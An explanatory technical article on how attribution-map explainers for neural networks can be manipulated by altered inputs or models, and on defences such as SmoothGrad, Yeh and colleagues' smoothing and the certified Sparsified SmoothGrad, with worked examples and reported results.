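# Choosing or designing stable explainers as a defence against manipulated explanations

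## How an explanation can change while the prediction stays the same

A neural network may perform millions of arithmetic operations to produce a prediction, and nobody can read the reason for the prediction directly from those operations. An explainer is a method that tries to supply a reason afterwards. It takes a trained model and a single input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and scores each feature of the input (a pixel, a field on the form) by how much the prediction depended on it. The full set of scores is called an attribution map, which for images is usually shown as a heat map over the picture.

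Developers use attribution maps to debug models, and auditors may treat them as evidence of how a system decides. Both uses depend on the map reflecting the model's behaviour rather than accidental details of the exact input, but it may not. Ghorbani and Abid (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, produced pairs of images that look the same to a person and get the same label, yet have very different attribution maps. Explanation manipulation means deliberately causing such a change while keeping the model's predictions the same or nearly so. People who rely on explanations can respond by choosing or building an explainer whose output is harder to change. Whoever controls the model can also respond by changing the model itself.

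### Eight standard explainers

The simplest explainer is the gradient map. For each pixel, it records how fast the score of the predicted class would change if that pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified this by replacing the network near the given image with its best linear approximation and using the size of each pixel's weight to measure its importance. One backward pass through the network gives the whole map.

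A gradient describes the model at only one point, so it can miss a feature's effect where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero and the model's only feature gets no credit. The paper's remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input to the real input. The baseline represents the absence of information and is often a black image. The method then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the change in that feature from the baseline to the real input. The resulting scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's outputs at the two inputs, a property called completeness.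 In the example, with a baseline of 0, the feature gets its full credit of 1. Each explanation takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which modifies the backward pass used to compute the gradient map. At every ReLU unit, it discards negative signals, which come from neurons that decrease the activation of interest. The resulting maps are much cleaner, but they no longer show the network's true gradient.

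*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. A fixed rule sets how each neuron divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed it. The rule must conserve the total, so the relevances in every layer sum to the prediction score (*What is relevant in a text document?*). LRP is a family of explainers, because there are several possible rules and different layers can use different ones.

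Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applies to convolutional networks, the standard design for images for much of the 2010s. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the image the network detected some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero. The result is blurry, and in the VGG network it is a grid of just 14 by 14 cells stretched over the whole image.

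These five explainers need access to the inside of the model. The other three can work by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides random parts of an image in thousands of different ways, records the class score for each masked version, and averages the masks using those scores as weights. A pixel is rated important if the class score tends to stay high when that pixel is visible.

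LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model that approximates the complicated one near that input. It samples inputs near the one of interest, collects the original model's predictions on them, fits a sparse linear model to those predictions, and counts the features with large coefficients as important (*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, 2019).

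SHAP is based on cooperative game theory, which studies how players should share a joint payoff. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added to those already present, across every possible order of adding the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) used results from game theory to show that, among explainers whose scores add up to the prediction, only Shapley values satisfy a short list of conditions. Calculating them exactly takes on the order of 2ᵈ model evaluations for d features, so KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, approximates them using sampling and weighted regression.

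All of these explainers rest on assumptions, which affect what counts as manipulation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1. Both results are correct, because each measures the change from a different baseline. So a difference between two attribution maps is evidence of interference only if the same explainer produced both with the same settings. RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP also draw random samples, so their output varies somewhat from run to run even without interference.

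### Changing the input and changing the model

In input manipulation, the person who submits an input for explanation makes a small change to it, while the model and the explainer stay the same. In model manipulation, whoever trains or supplies the model swaps in one that gives almost the same predictions but different explanations for the same inputs and explainer.

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write g(f, x) for the explanation of model f at input x. Input manipulation changes x to x′, with f(x′) ≈ f(x) but g(f, x′) ≠ g(f, x). Model manipulation changes f to f′, with f′(x) ≈ f(x) for every x in the data but g(f′, x) ≠ g(f, x).

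The person who supplies a model and the person who supplies its input can have different reasons to manipulate an explanation. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with credit scoring. A lender that discriminates by race or sex could supply a model whose explanations hide the discrimination. An applicant could alter an application so that a lawful decision seems to rest on a forbidden feature.

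Researchers also differ on how much of the model's output must stay fixed. Some require only that the predicted label stay the same. Others require every class score to stay roughly the same, which is harder for a manipulator to achieve but more worrying when they do, since no check on the outputs would detect the changed explanation.

A manipulated model may match the original's predictions on the data without matching them on every possible input. If two models gave the same output on every possible input, their gradients and Integrated Gradients would also be identical. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and think any attribution method should have it. To change the explanations from a method with this property, a manipulated model has to give different outputs from the original on some inputs. Those inputs can be unlike any real data, or "off-manifold",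 which ordinary accuracy tests don't cover. Defending against a supplier who exploits them requires different tools from defending against a doctored input.

### Why gradients move

The mathematics of input manipulation is clearest for the gradient map. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, write the change in the gradient, for a small change Δx in the input, as approximately

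change in gradient ≈ H · Δx

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j measures how fast the i-th component of the gradient changes as feature j changes. A linear model has a Hessian of zeros, so no change to the input can move its gradient map at all. A strongly curved model has large entries, and a tiny step can turn the gradient a long way.

That alone would be no surprise if the output moved just as much, but it need not. Take a model with two features:

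f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(200 x₂)

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(200x₂) has gradient (1, 2 cos(200x₂)). At x₂ = 0, the gradient is (1, 2), so the gradient map ranks the second feature as twice as important as the first. If x₂ increases to 0.00785 while x₁ stays fixed, the output rises by only about 0.01, but the gradient becomes approximately (1, 0), and the map now gives the second feature almost no importance.

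This happens because differentiation magnifies fast ripples. This ripple is only 0.01 high, but each derivative multiplies its height by 200, so it adds up to 0.01 to the output, 2 to the gradient and 400 to the Hessian. It would barely show up in a test of the model's predictions, yet it determines which feature ranks highest.

The approximation H · Δx holds only for steps so short that the Hessian stays about the same, and the step in this example is too long. The second derivative with respect to x₂ is −400 sin(200 x₂), which is zero at the starting point, so H · Δx computed there predicts no change. Dombrowski and colleagues handle longer steps by adding up the curvature along the path between the two inputs. If the norm of the Hessian never exceeds H*, the gradient cannot change by more than H* times the length of the path. Here the limit is 400 × 0.00785 = 3.14, and the actual change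 is 2. Limiting curvature therefore limits manipulation, which is the starting point for training methods that flatten the model.

Most people who asked what this model depends on would be better served by (1, 0) than by (1, 2), even though (1, 2) is the explanation for the original input and (1, 0) is the one for the manipulated input. The sine term can never shift the output by more than 0.01 in either direction, whereas x₁ can move it by any amount. Both gradients are correct derivatives, but they are unreliable as explanations because each holds only over a tiny region of input space. This is the reason to use smoothing, which averages an explanation over many slightly perturbed copies of the input.

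The choice of explainer matters too. From the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the input (1, 0) the scores (1, 0), and gives (1, 0.00785) the scores (1, 0.01). The step that reversed the gradient map's ranking barely changes these scores. This is only weak evidence that Integrated Gradients is stable in general, because the function here is a sum of separate one-feature terms and each score equals the change in its own term. When features interact, completeness fixes only the total of the scores, so credit can shift from one feature to another. In their tests on image networks, Ghorbani and Abid found that Integrated Gradients maps could also change drastically.

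Many real networks consist of ReLU units, so their output is piecewise linear, like a surface made of flat facets. The gradient is constant and the Hessian is zero within a facet, so all the curvature is at the edges between facets, where the gradient jumps. Sarpong and Commey explain that a small step across an edge changes the attribution abruptly but leaves the prediction nearly unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues extend their limit on the gradient's movement to cover this case.

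Manipulation is also easier because an image has far more input values than the classifier has outputs. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values, while the classifier has ten outputs. To first order, keeping all ten outputs fixed places ten constraints on a change to the image. This leaves more than three thousand independent directions in which the image can change, and moving it along any of them may change the gradient's direction.

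Explanations can also change without deliberate manipulation. Dombrowski and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with a standard deviation between 0.5% and 2.5% of the input range. The network's accuracy fell only slightly, while the similarity between the explanations before and after the noise fell much faster. A change designed to alter the explanation can be expected to alter it more than random noise of the same size.

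### Measuring the difference between two maps

Whether an explainer counts as stable depends on how the similarity between two attribution maps is measured, and the usual measures can give very different results. Suppose an explainer scores a model's five features as A = (10, 5, 4, 3, 1) before a change to the input and B = (10, 3, 4, 5, 1) after it. The second and fourth features have swapped scores.

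Top-K overlap is the share of the K highest-scoring features that the two maps have in common. With K = 2, the top features are 1 and 2 in map A and 1 and 4 in map B, so the overlap is one half. Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete orderings and ignores the sizes of the scores. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how closely one map follows a straight-line function of the other. Structural similarity (SSIM), from image processing, compares two pictures patch by patch on average brightness, contrast and pattern, and is meant to track what a viewer would notice. The SSIM values in the table use all five scores as a single patch and omit the small constants that normally prevent division by zero. The table's last column shows what happens when every score in B doubles.

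| Measure | A against B | A against B doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 overlap | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| SSIM (one patch) | 0.91 | 0.58 |

The Pearson correlation is high, at 0.91, because the one large score, which did not change, dominates the calculation. It may be a fair summary for someone looking at a heat map. But it is misleading for a rejected loan applicant who receives the two main reasons for the decision, because half of that explanation has changed.

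The last column concerns scale. Tang and colleagues consider an explanation unchanged when all its scores are multiplied by the same positive number, because the relative importance of the features stays the same. This scaling does not affect top-K overlap or the two correlations, but it can change SSIM and mean squared error. Dombrowski and colleagues report both of these alongside Pearson correlation. An explainer can therefore look stable in one study and fragile in another with no real difference in its behaviour.

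### The explainer or the model

An explanation depends on an input, a model and an explainer. The attacker often controls the input, which leaves the explainer and the model to defend. An explainer-side defence changes how the explanation is computed without changing the model's predictions. A model-side defence retrains or alters the model so that its explanations change less. Tang and colleagues favour model-side defences, partly because a model with steadier gradients should benefit many explainers at once, whereas a more stable explainer helps only the people who use it. Baniecki and Biecek describe which approach is more effective as an open debate.

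An outside auditor, such as a regulator or journalist examining a lender's model, can often control only the explainer. The auditor cannot retrain the lender's model, and retraining a copy would produce a different model, whose explanations would not describe the one that turned people down. The lender could apply a model-side defence, but the lender is the suspect if the concern is that the model was manipulated.

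The choice narrows further for an auditor who can only submit inputs and read the answers. This auditor can't smooth gradients or pass relevance through the model's layers, and must use explainers like RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP. These query the model on masked or synthetic inputs, many of which are off-manifold, and a dishonest supplier can make the model behave differently on those off-manifold inputs.

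## Smoothing any explainer: the method of Yeh and colleagues

The averaging that steadies a gradient map can be applied to any explainer that scores features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations*, made it a general method and tried to answer the objection that smoothing might make an explanation steadier only by making it less accurate. They defined one measure of how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly and another of how inaccurately it describes the model, and argued that moderate smoothing reduces both.

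### Max-sensitivity and infidelity

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation within a given distance r of the input:

SENS_MAX(Φ, f, x, r) = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here Φ(f, x) is the attribution map that Baniecki and Biecek write as g(f, x), and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The previous section used the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(200x₂). At the input (0, 0) with r = 0.00785, its gradient map has a max-sensitivity of about 2, because the second feature's score can fall from 2 to 0 within that distance.

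An explainer that gives every pixel of every image a score of 1 has a max-sensitivity of zero, which is a perfect result. Nobody can manipulate it, but its maps contain no information about the model or the image. Low sensitivity is therefore useful only if the map also matches the model's behaviour.

Infidelity measures the mismatch. It subtracts a perturbation I from the input and compares the change in output that the map implies with the change the model shows:

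INFD(Φ, f, x) = E_I[(IᵀΦ(f, x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The term IᵀΦ(f, x) multiplies each feature's score by the change in that feature and sums the results. E_I is the average over random perturbations I. In the sine model, the perturbation I = (0, 0.1) lowers the second feature from 0 to −0.1 and changes the output by 0.0091. The gradient map (1, 2) implies a change of 0.2, so its squared error is 0.036. The map (1, 0) implies no change, so its squared error is only 0.00008.

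An explainer's infidelity depends heavily on the choice of perturbations, so an infidelity figure means little without knowing which perturbations were used. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient map has the lowest possible infidelity when the perturbation I is a vanishingly small change to one feature at a time. When I is always the full difference between the input and one fixed baseline, any explainer with the completeness property, such as Integrated Gradients, has an infidelity of zero. Another choice of I favours Shapley values.

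Yeh and colleagues also chose a perturbation first and then solved for the map that minimises infidelity. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, which they estimated by random sampling. One resulting explainer, Square, minimises infidelity for perturbations that remove a random square patch of the image. Another, Noisy Baseline, does so when the baseline contains random noise.

### Averaging over a neighbourhood

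To smooth an explainer, Yeh and colleagues replace its map at x with a weighted average of its maps at points z around x:

Φₖ(f, x) = ∫ Φ(f, z) k(x, z) dz

The kernel k sets the weight of each point, and the weights add up to 1. With a Gaussian kernel and the gradient as the explainer, the method is SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017 to clean up noisy gradient maps. In practice, an average over a finite sample replaces the integral. Yeh and colleagues used 200 points in their experiments, so a smoothed explanation takes 200 times as much computation as a plain one. For Integrated Gradients, this is between 4,000 and 60,000 gradient computations.

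In the sine model, smoothing with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ multiplies the second component of the gradient by exp(−(200σ)²/2). If σ = 0.01, the factor is exp(−2), or about 0.135. The map at (0, 0) changes from (1, 2) to (1, 0.27), and the map at (0, 0.00785) is still about (1, 0). The first feature now ranks highest at both inputs, so the step between them no longer reverses the ranking. The first feature also ranks highest at every other input, since the second score never exceeds 0.27.

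Smoothing also lowers infidelity. For I = (0, 0.1), the smoothed map implies a change of 0.027, while the true change is 0.0091. The squared error is about 0.0003, less than a hundredth of the gradient map's.

But the smoothed map is now wrong about very small changes in the input. If x₂ changes by 0.001, the output changes by 0.0020, as the original gradient predicts, while the smoothed map implies a change of only 0.0003. The error arises because SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of a different model, whose output at each point is the Gaussian-weighted average of the original model's outputs nearby. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) prove this equivalence in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*.

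The blur does little harm in the sine model, because the ripple it removes hardly affects the output. It may do more harm in real networks. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, point out that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels for their predictions. A grainy gradient map may then reflect the network accurately, and SmoothGrad hides the graininess by removing the fast variations.

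### What the two theorems guarantee

Theorem 4.1 limits the sensitivity of a smoothed explanation:

SENS_MAX(Φₖ, f, x, r) ≤ ∫ SENS_MAX(Φ, f, z, r) k(x, z) dz

The smoothed map's max-sensitivity at x is at most the average of the original map's max-sensitivities around x. This follows because moving the input moves all the points in the average by the same amount, so the change in the smoothed map is the average of the changes at those points. The length of an average of vectors can't exceed the average of their lengths.

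This helps most when the input is beside a sharp edge in the model and most of its neighbours are not. If the neighbours are all just as sensitive, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. This is true of the sine model. With r = 0.00785, the gradient map's max-sensitivity is about 2 or more at every point, so the theorem's upper bound for the smoothed map is also at least about 2. The smoothed map's actual max-sensitivity at (0, 0) is 0.27. Nearly all of the reduction comes from positive and negative slopes cancelling out, which the theorem does not account for.

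Wang and colleagues show that if the model's output never exceeds F in absolute value, the SmoothGrad map changes by at most 2F/σ² times the distance the input moves. Doubling the noise level σ therefore cuts the limit to a quarter. For a model that outputs probabilities, with σ = 0.2, the limit is 50 times the distance. But noise also shrinks the scores, and when they are very small, features can change rank while the map stays within the limit. Sparsified SmoothGrad, a variant of the method, has a certificate for the ranking itself.

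Theorem 4.2 concerns infidelity. Part of its motivation is a separate result of Yeh and colleagues: if a map changes much more than the model's output does, then the map must have a large infidelity somewhere nearby. An unstable explanation of a steady model is bound to be wrong at some point in the neighbourhood, which leaves room for smoothing to help. The theorem is

INFD(Φₖ, f, x) ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × ∫ INFD(Φ, f, z) k(x, z) dz

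C₁ and C₂ are ratios with the same denominator, which is the average squared error when the map from each neighbouring point z is used to predict the model's response to the perturbation I at x. The numerator of C₁ is the average squared difference between the model's actual responses at z and at x. The numerator of C₂ uses the same errors as the denominator but averages them over the neighbourhood before squaring. Each constant is the largest value of its ratio over all inputs.

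C₁ is small when the model's response to I varies little across the neighbourhood but the explanation varies a lot. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small when the errors of neighbouring maps are in opposite directions and cancel. Smoothing is guaranteed to reduce infidelity below the local average if C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2, about 0.71, but this range is too wide because the denominator, 1 − 2√C₁, is positive only when C₁ is below 1/4.

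They give an example in which the errors cancel almost perfectly. A function of two features, a and b, rises like a staircase, depending only on a on some steps and only on b on the others. At (20, 11.9) its gradient is (1, 0), and at (20, 12.1) it is (0, 1). Raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the output from 16 to 18. The first gradient implies no increase, which is 2 too low, and the second implies an increase of 4, which is 2 too high. Averaging the gradients over a wide area gives roughly (0.5, 0.5), which implies the correct increase of 2.

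The sine model also meets the conditions. The inequality applies to each input separately, and at (0, 0), with I = (0, 0.1), the two ratios are about 0.006 and 0.016. The theorem then limits the smoothed map's infidelity to about 2% of the local average. The constants are much harder to find for a large network, and a NeurIPS reviewer of *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019) asked whether anyone could estimate them in practice. Support for smoothing real networks comes mainly from experiments.

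### The experiments on images

Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), averaging each result over 50 images. They smoothed with a uniform kernel rather than a Gaussian one, changing each pixel by up to 0.2. They measured max-sensitivity over changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They first scaled every map to length 1, so an explainer could not look stable merely because its scores were small. On this scale, two maps with nothing in common, meaning they are at right angles, are 1.41 apart.

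For local explanations on MNIST, meaning maps not multiplied by the input, smoothing cut the gradient map's sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Integrated Gradients improved almost as much, with sensitivity falling from 0.77 to 0.22 and infidelity from 2.75 to 1.52. The next table covers global explanations, which multiply each pixel's score by that pixel's difference from the baseline. Lower is better for both measures, and infidelity figures are comparable only within a dataset.

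| Explainer | MNIST: sensitivity | MNIST: infidelity | CIFAR-10: sensitivity | CIFAR-10: infidelity | ImageNet: sensitivity | ImageNet: infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 2.38 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.28 | 1.89 | 1.15 | 13.94 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 16.03 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 0.26 | 1.72 | 0.90 | 15.90 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
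| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 2.38 | 1.18 | 15.99 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| Guided Backpropagation, smoothed | 0.29 | 1.88 | 1.15 | 13.93 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.35 | 1.20 | 0.93 | 5.78 | – | – |
| Square | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 2.27 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that smoothing improves both measures for every explainer on every dataset, but the table doesn't fully support this. On CIFAR-10, the gradient map's sensitivity is 1.15 with or without smoothing. On ImageNet, smoothing roughly halves sensitivity but barely changes infidelity. It never makes infidelity worse, though, which partly answers the original objection.

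Comparing different explainers also shows that low infidelity does not always come with low sensitivity. On ImageNet, Square has by far the lowest infidelity, 0.04, but also the highest sensitivity, 1.33, which is close to the distance between unrelated maps. Its low infidelity is expected, because these tests used the perturbations that Square is designed for. Some of its sensitivity may be sampling noise, because Yeh and colleagues estimated its scores from 20,000 random perturbations, which is not many for a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels. Even so, choosing an explainer for ImageNet by stability alone would have meant rejecting the one with the lowest infidelity.

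When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. The NeurIPS reviewer estimated from this curve that the best radius was about 1, five times the value in the main experiments, so the table may understate how well tuned smoothing can work. An auditor would still have to find the right radius for each model.

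Later authors describe this as a trade-off. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that SmoothGrad involves a trade-off, whereas Yeh and colleagues had concluded that there need not be one. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, show that the limit on how far the smoothed map can be from the original gradient grows in proportion to the noise. In return, the maps depend less on chance differences in training. For two ImageNet networks trained on separate sets of 500,000 photographs, smoothing raised the SSIM between their gradient maps from 0.16 to 0.23.

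Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of a faithful map. Ye and Farnia compare the map with the unsmoothed gradient, so almost any smoothing counts as a loss, while Yeh and colleagues compare it with the model's response to sizeable perturbations. In the sine example, smoothing moves the map far from the gradient but much closer to the model's response to a change of 0.1, so both accounts are correct. The rising end of Yeh and colleagues' MNIST curve shows a trade-off even by their own measure.

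They also ran a small study with 16 participants. Each picture had a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied only on the image and another only on the caption, and participants had to work out from the attribution map which half the network was using. Each participant saw one map from each of four explainers for each network, giving 32 answers per explainer. Participants were right 47% of the time with the gradient map, 50% with the smoothed gradient, 53% with Integrated Gradients and 88% with a map designed to minimise infidelity for this task.

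Guessing would give 50%. The plain and smoothed gradients differed by one correct answer out of 32 (15 versus 16), so the study offers no evidence that smoothing helps people understand a model. It is better evidence for infidelity as a measure, although the winning explainer had an advantage because its perturbations removed exactly one half of the picture or the other, which was the distinction participants had to make.

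### Smoothing against an attacker

Max-sensitivity is a worst case by definition, but Yeh and colleagues estimated it by trying 50 random points around each image and taking the largest change. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a random step typically has only about 2% of its length along any one chosen direction. If the explanation is fragile in just a few directions, 50 random steps will probably miss most of the damage that an attacker, who doesn't search at random, could do. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) found SmoothGrad very steady, but its test has the same weakness because it used ten random neighbours of each input.

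A proper test computes the smoothed map, finds the change to the input that would alter it most, takes a small step in that direction and repeats. Dombrowski and colleagues raised the possibility of such a test in an earlier paper, *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019). They found that SmoothGrad and their own alternative, β-smoothing, were both substantially more robust than the plain gradient. β-smoothing needs less computation than SmoothGrad. It computes the explanation from a copy of the network that replaces each ReLU with softplus, a rounded function, while the original network still makes the predictions.

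Wang and colleagues attacked each explainer at four strengths, using 500 images from CIFAR-10, 500 flower photographs and 1,000 images from ImageNet. SmoothGrad and a version of it with uniform noise held up better than the gradient map and Integrated Gradients on most measures of similarity. They also note that attacking SmoothGrad takes far more computation than attacking the plain gradient, so a manipulator might attack the plain gradient and hope that the altered image also changes the smoothed map. In their analysis, this is less likely to work when the model's surface is smooth.

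The gains look smaller in a later test. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, directly attacked smoothed maps on CIFAR-10, averaging over 300 samples. On an ordinary network, smoothing raised the share of top features kept under attack from 34% to 39% for the gradient map, which is little protection, and from 47% to 53% for Integrated Gradients. On three networks already trained for robustness, smoothing the gradient map lowered the share kept from 66% to 63% on one and from 65% to 61% on another, and left it at 84% on the third.

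Wang and Kong attribute the difference between their results and those of Yeh and colleagues to the measures used: they compared rankings, while Yeh and colleagues used Euclidean distance. That can be only part of the reason, because Euclidean distance between maps of length 1 depends only on the angle, which Wang and Kong regard as a good substitute for ranking. The difference between 50 random steps and a deliberate search seems a more likely cause, though the two groups also used different networks and amounts of smoothing.

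Smoothing did better on tabular data, which has far fewer features than images. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), the gradient map of an ordinary network kept 88% of its top eight features under attack on Adult, a census dataset, and SmoothGrad kept 94%. On COMPAS, a set of criminal records, the gradient map kept 84% and SmoothGrad kept 93%.

All of these attacks add a small amount to each input value, and the neighbourhood in Theorem 4.1 consists of inputs changed in the same way. In *On Smoothed Explanations*, Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) found that smoothed explanations resist mainly this kind of attack, and that a combination of additive and non-additive changes could still manipulate them. Shifting or slightly warping a picture is a typical non-additive change. A viewer may not notice a shift of one pixel, but it can change thousands of pixel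 values by large amounts, so the shifted picture may lie far outside the neighbourhood that the smoothing covers.

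## Sparsified SmoothGrad: an explainer with a proven bound

An attack test covers only the attacks that somebody tried. SmoothGrad's explanations looked stable under 50 random steps but much less stable under a deliberate search, and a better search might change them even more. A certificate removes this uncertainty because it is a proven limit on how far an explanation can change under any perturbation up to a stated size. In 2019, Levine, Singla and Feizi published a certificate for Sparsified SmoothGrad, an attribution method they designed because plain SmoothGrad gave them no usable guarantee. For a chosen K, the certificate guarantees that at least a certain number of the K highest-scoring pixels stay in the top K.

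### From noisy gradients to a guaranteed overlap

Like SmoothGrad, Sparsified SmoothGrad adds noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and computes a gradient map for each. It then scales the scores in each map to lie between 0 and 1, sets the top fraction τ (say, 10%) to 1 and the rest to 0, and averages the maps. A pixel's final score is the share of noisy copies in which it made the top fraction, so a score of 0.80 means four copies out of five.

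The certificate starts with two pixels, one of which scores higher than the other. An attacker who moves the image by a Euclidean distance of up to ρ may be able to reverse their order if the scores are close. Levine and colleagues work out how close they have to be, using a floor function:

L(z) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − 2ρ/σ)

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If one pixel scores z and another scores L(z) or less, no change of size ρ or less can put the second above the first. With 2ρ/σ = 0.2, a score of 0.80 has a floor of 0.74, because Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84, subtracting 0.2 leaves 0.64, and Φ(0.64) is 0.74.

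The result for pairs of pixels also gives a bound on top-K overlap. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest, at least i of the top K pixels stay in the top K if the floor of the i-th score is at least as high as the (2K − i)-th score. The largest such i gives the bound. Suppose K = 4, the third-highest score is 0.80 with a floor of 0.74, and the fifth-highest score is 0.66. The condition holds for i = 3 because 0.74 is higher than 0.66, so at least three of the top four pixels stay.

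The proof is by counting. If only two of the original top four pixels stayed, two new pixels would have entered, at least one of which had ranked sixth or lower. But each of the original top three still scores at least as high as any pixel that had ranked fifth or lower. If that newcomer is in the top four, all three must be there too, which contradicts the assumption that only two stayed.

This argument would still work if the rule used the next score down, number 2K − i + 1, so the published rule is slightly stricter than necessary. The published rule can never certify that all K pixels stay, because for i = K it compares a score's floor with the score itself. The difference hardly matters when K is in the thousands.

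### Why the floor holds

Write h̄ᵢ(x) for the score of pixel i at image x, averaged over all possible noise. Theorem 1 applies to any function h whose scores lie between 0 and 1, and to any altered image x̃ within a distance ρ of x:

if Φ(Φ⁻¹(h̄ᵢ(x)) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h̄ⱼ(x), then h̄ᵢ(x̃) ≥ h̄ⱼ(x̃)

The bound follows from a lemma about a single pixel. When the image moves by a distance ρ, Φ⁻¹(h̄ᵢ) changes by at most ρ/σ, so it is Lipschitz-continuous with constant 1/σ.

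The noisy copies form a cloud of points centred on the image, and pixel i's score is the share of the cloud inside the region where pixel i makes the top fraction. Moving the image moves the cloud. Among all regions that hold a given share at the start, the one that loses the most is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Levine and colleagues take this fact from work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter on certificates for classifiers. Along the direction of the move, the cloud is a bell curve, so the share inside the half-space falls from Φ(a) to Φ(a − ρ/σ), and pixel i's score can fall no further than that.

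The attacker can lower one pixel by ρ/σ on this scale and raise the other by the same amount, which explains the 2 in the floor function. In the example, the pixel at 0.80 can fall only to 0.77, and a pixel at 0.74 can rise only to 0.77.

The proof holds for any network. The certificate needs only the averaged scores, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues' limit on the gradient's movement requires a bound on the network's curvature, which is hard to find for a large model. The certificate would also work for Integrated Gradients or any other explainer with scores between 0 and 1. It is useful to an auditor who has only a possibly altered image, because a certificate computed at that image also covers the original if the two are within ρ of each other.

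### Sampling error and the need to sparsify

In practice, the average covers only a finite number of copies, q. For an image with n input values, every score is within c of its exact value with probability at least p, where

c = √( ln(2n / (1 − p)) / (2q) )

The floor must allow for this error in both scores, so it becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(z − c) − 2ρ/σ) − c. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours (150,528 input values), the error at 95% confidence is 0.395 with 50 copies and 0.031 with 8,192. With 8,192 copies, the floor of a 0.80 score drops from 0.74 to about 0.67, still above the fifth score in the example. With 50 copies, that floor is below zero and guarantees nothing, and even a perfect score of 1 has a floor of only 0.13.

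Even 8,192 copies are too few for plain SmoothGrad because its scores, scaled by the largest gradient in each map, are too close together. A pixel with a score of 0.10 has a floor of about 0.015, so the certificate protects it only from pixels with scores near zero. Levine and colleagues got an empty certificate for plain SmoothGrad. For Quadratic SmoothGrad, which averages the squares of the gradients, the best certified overlap was only 0.023%.

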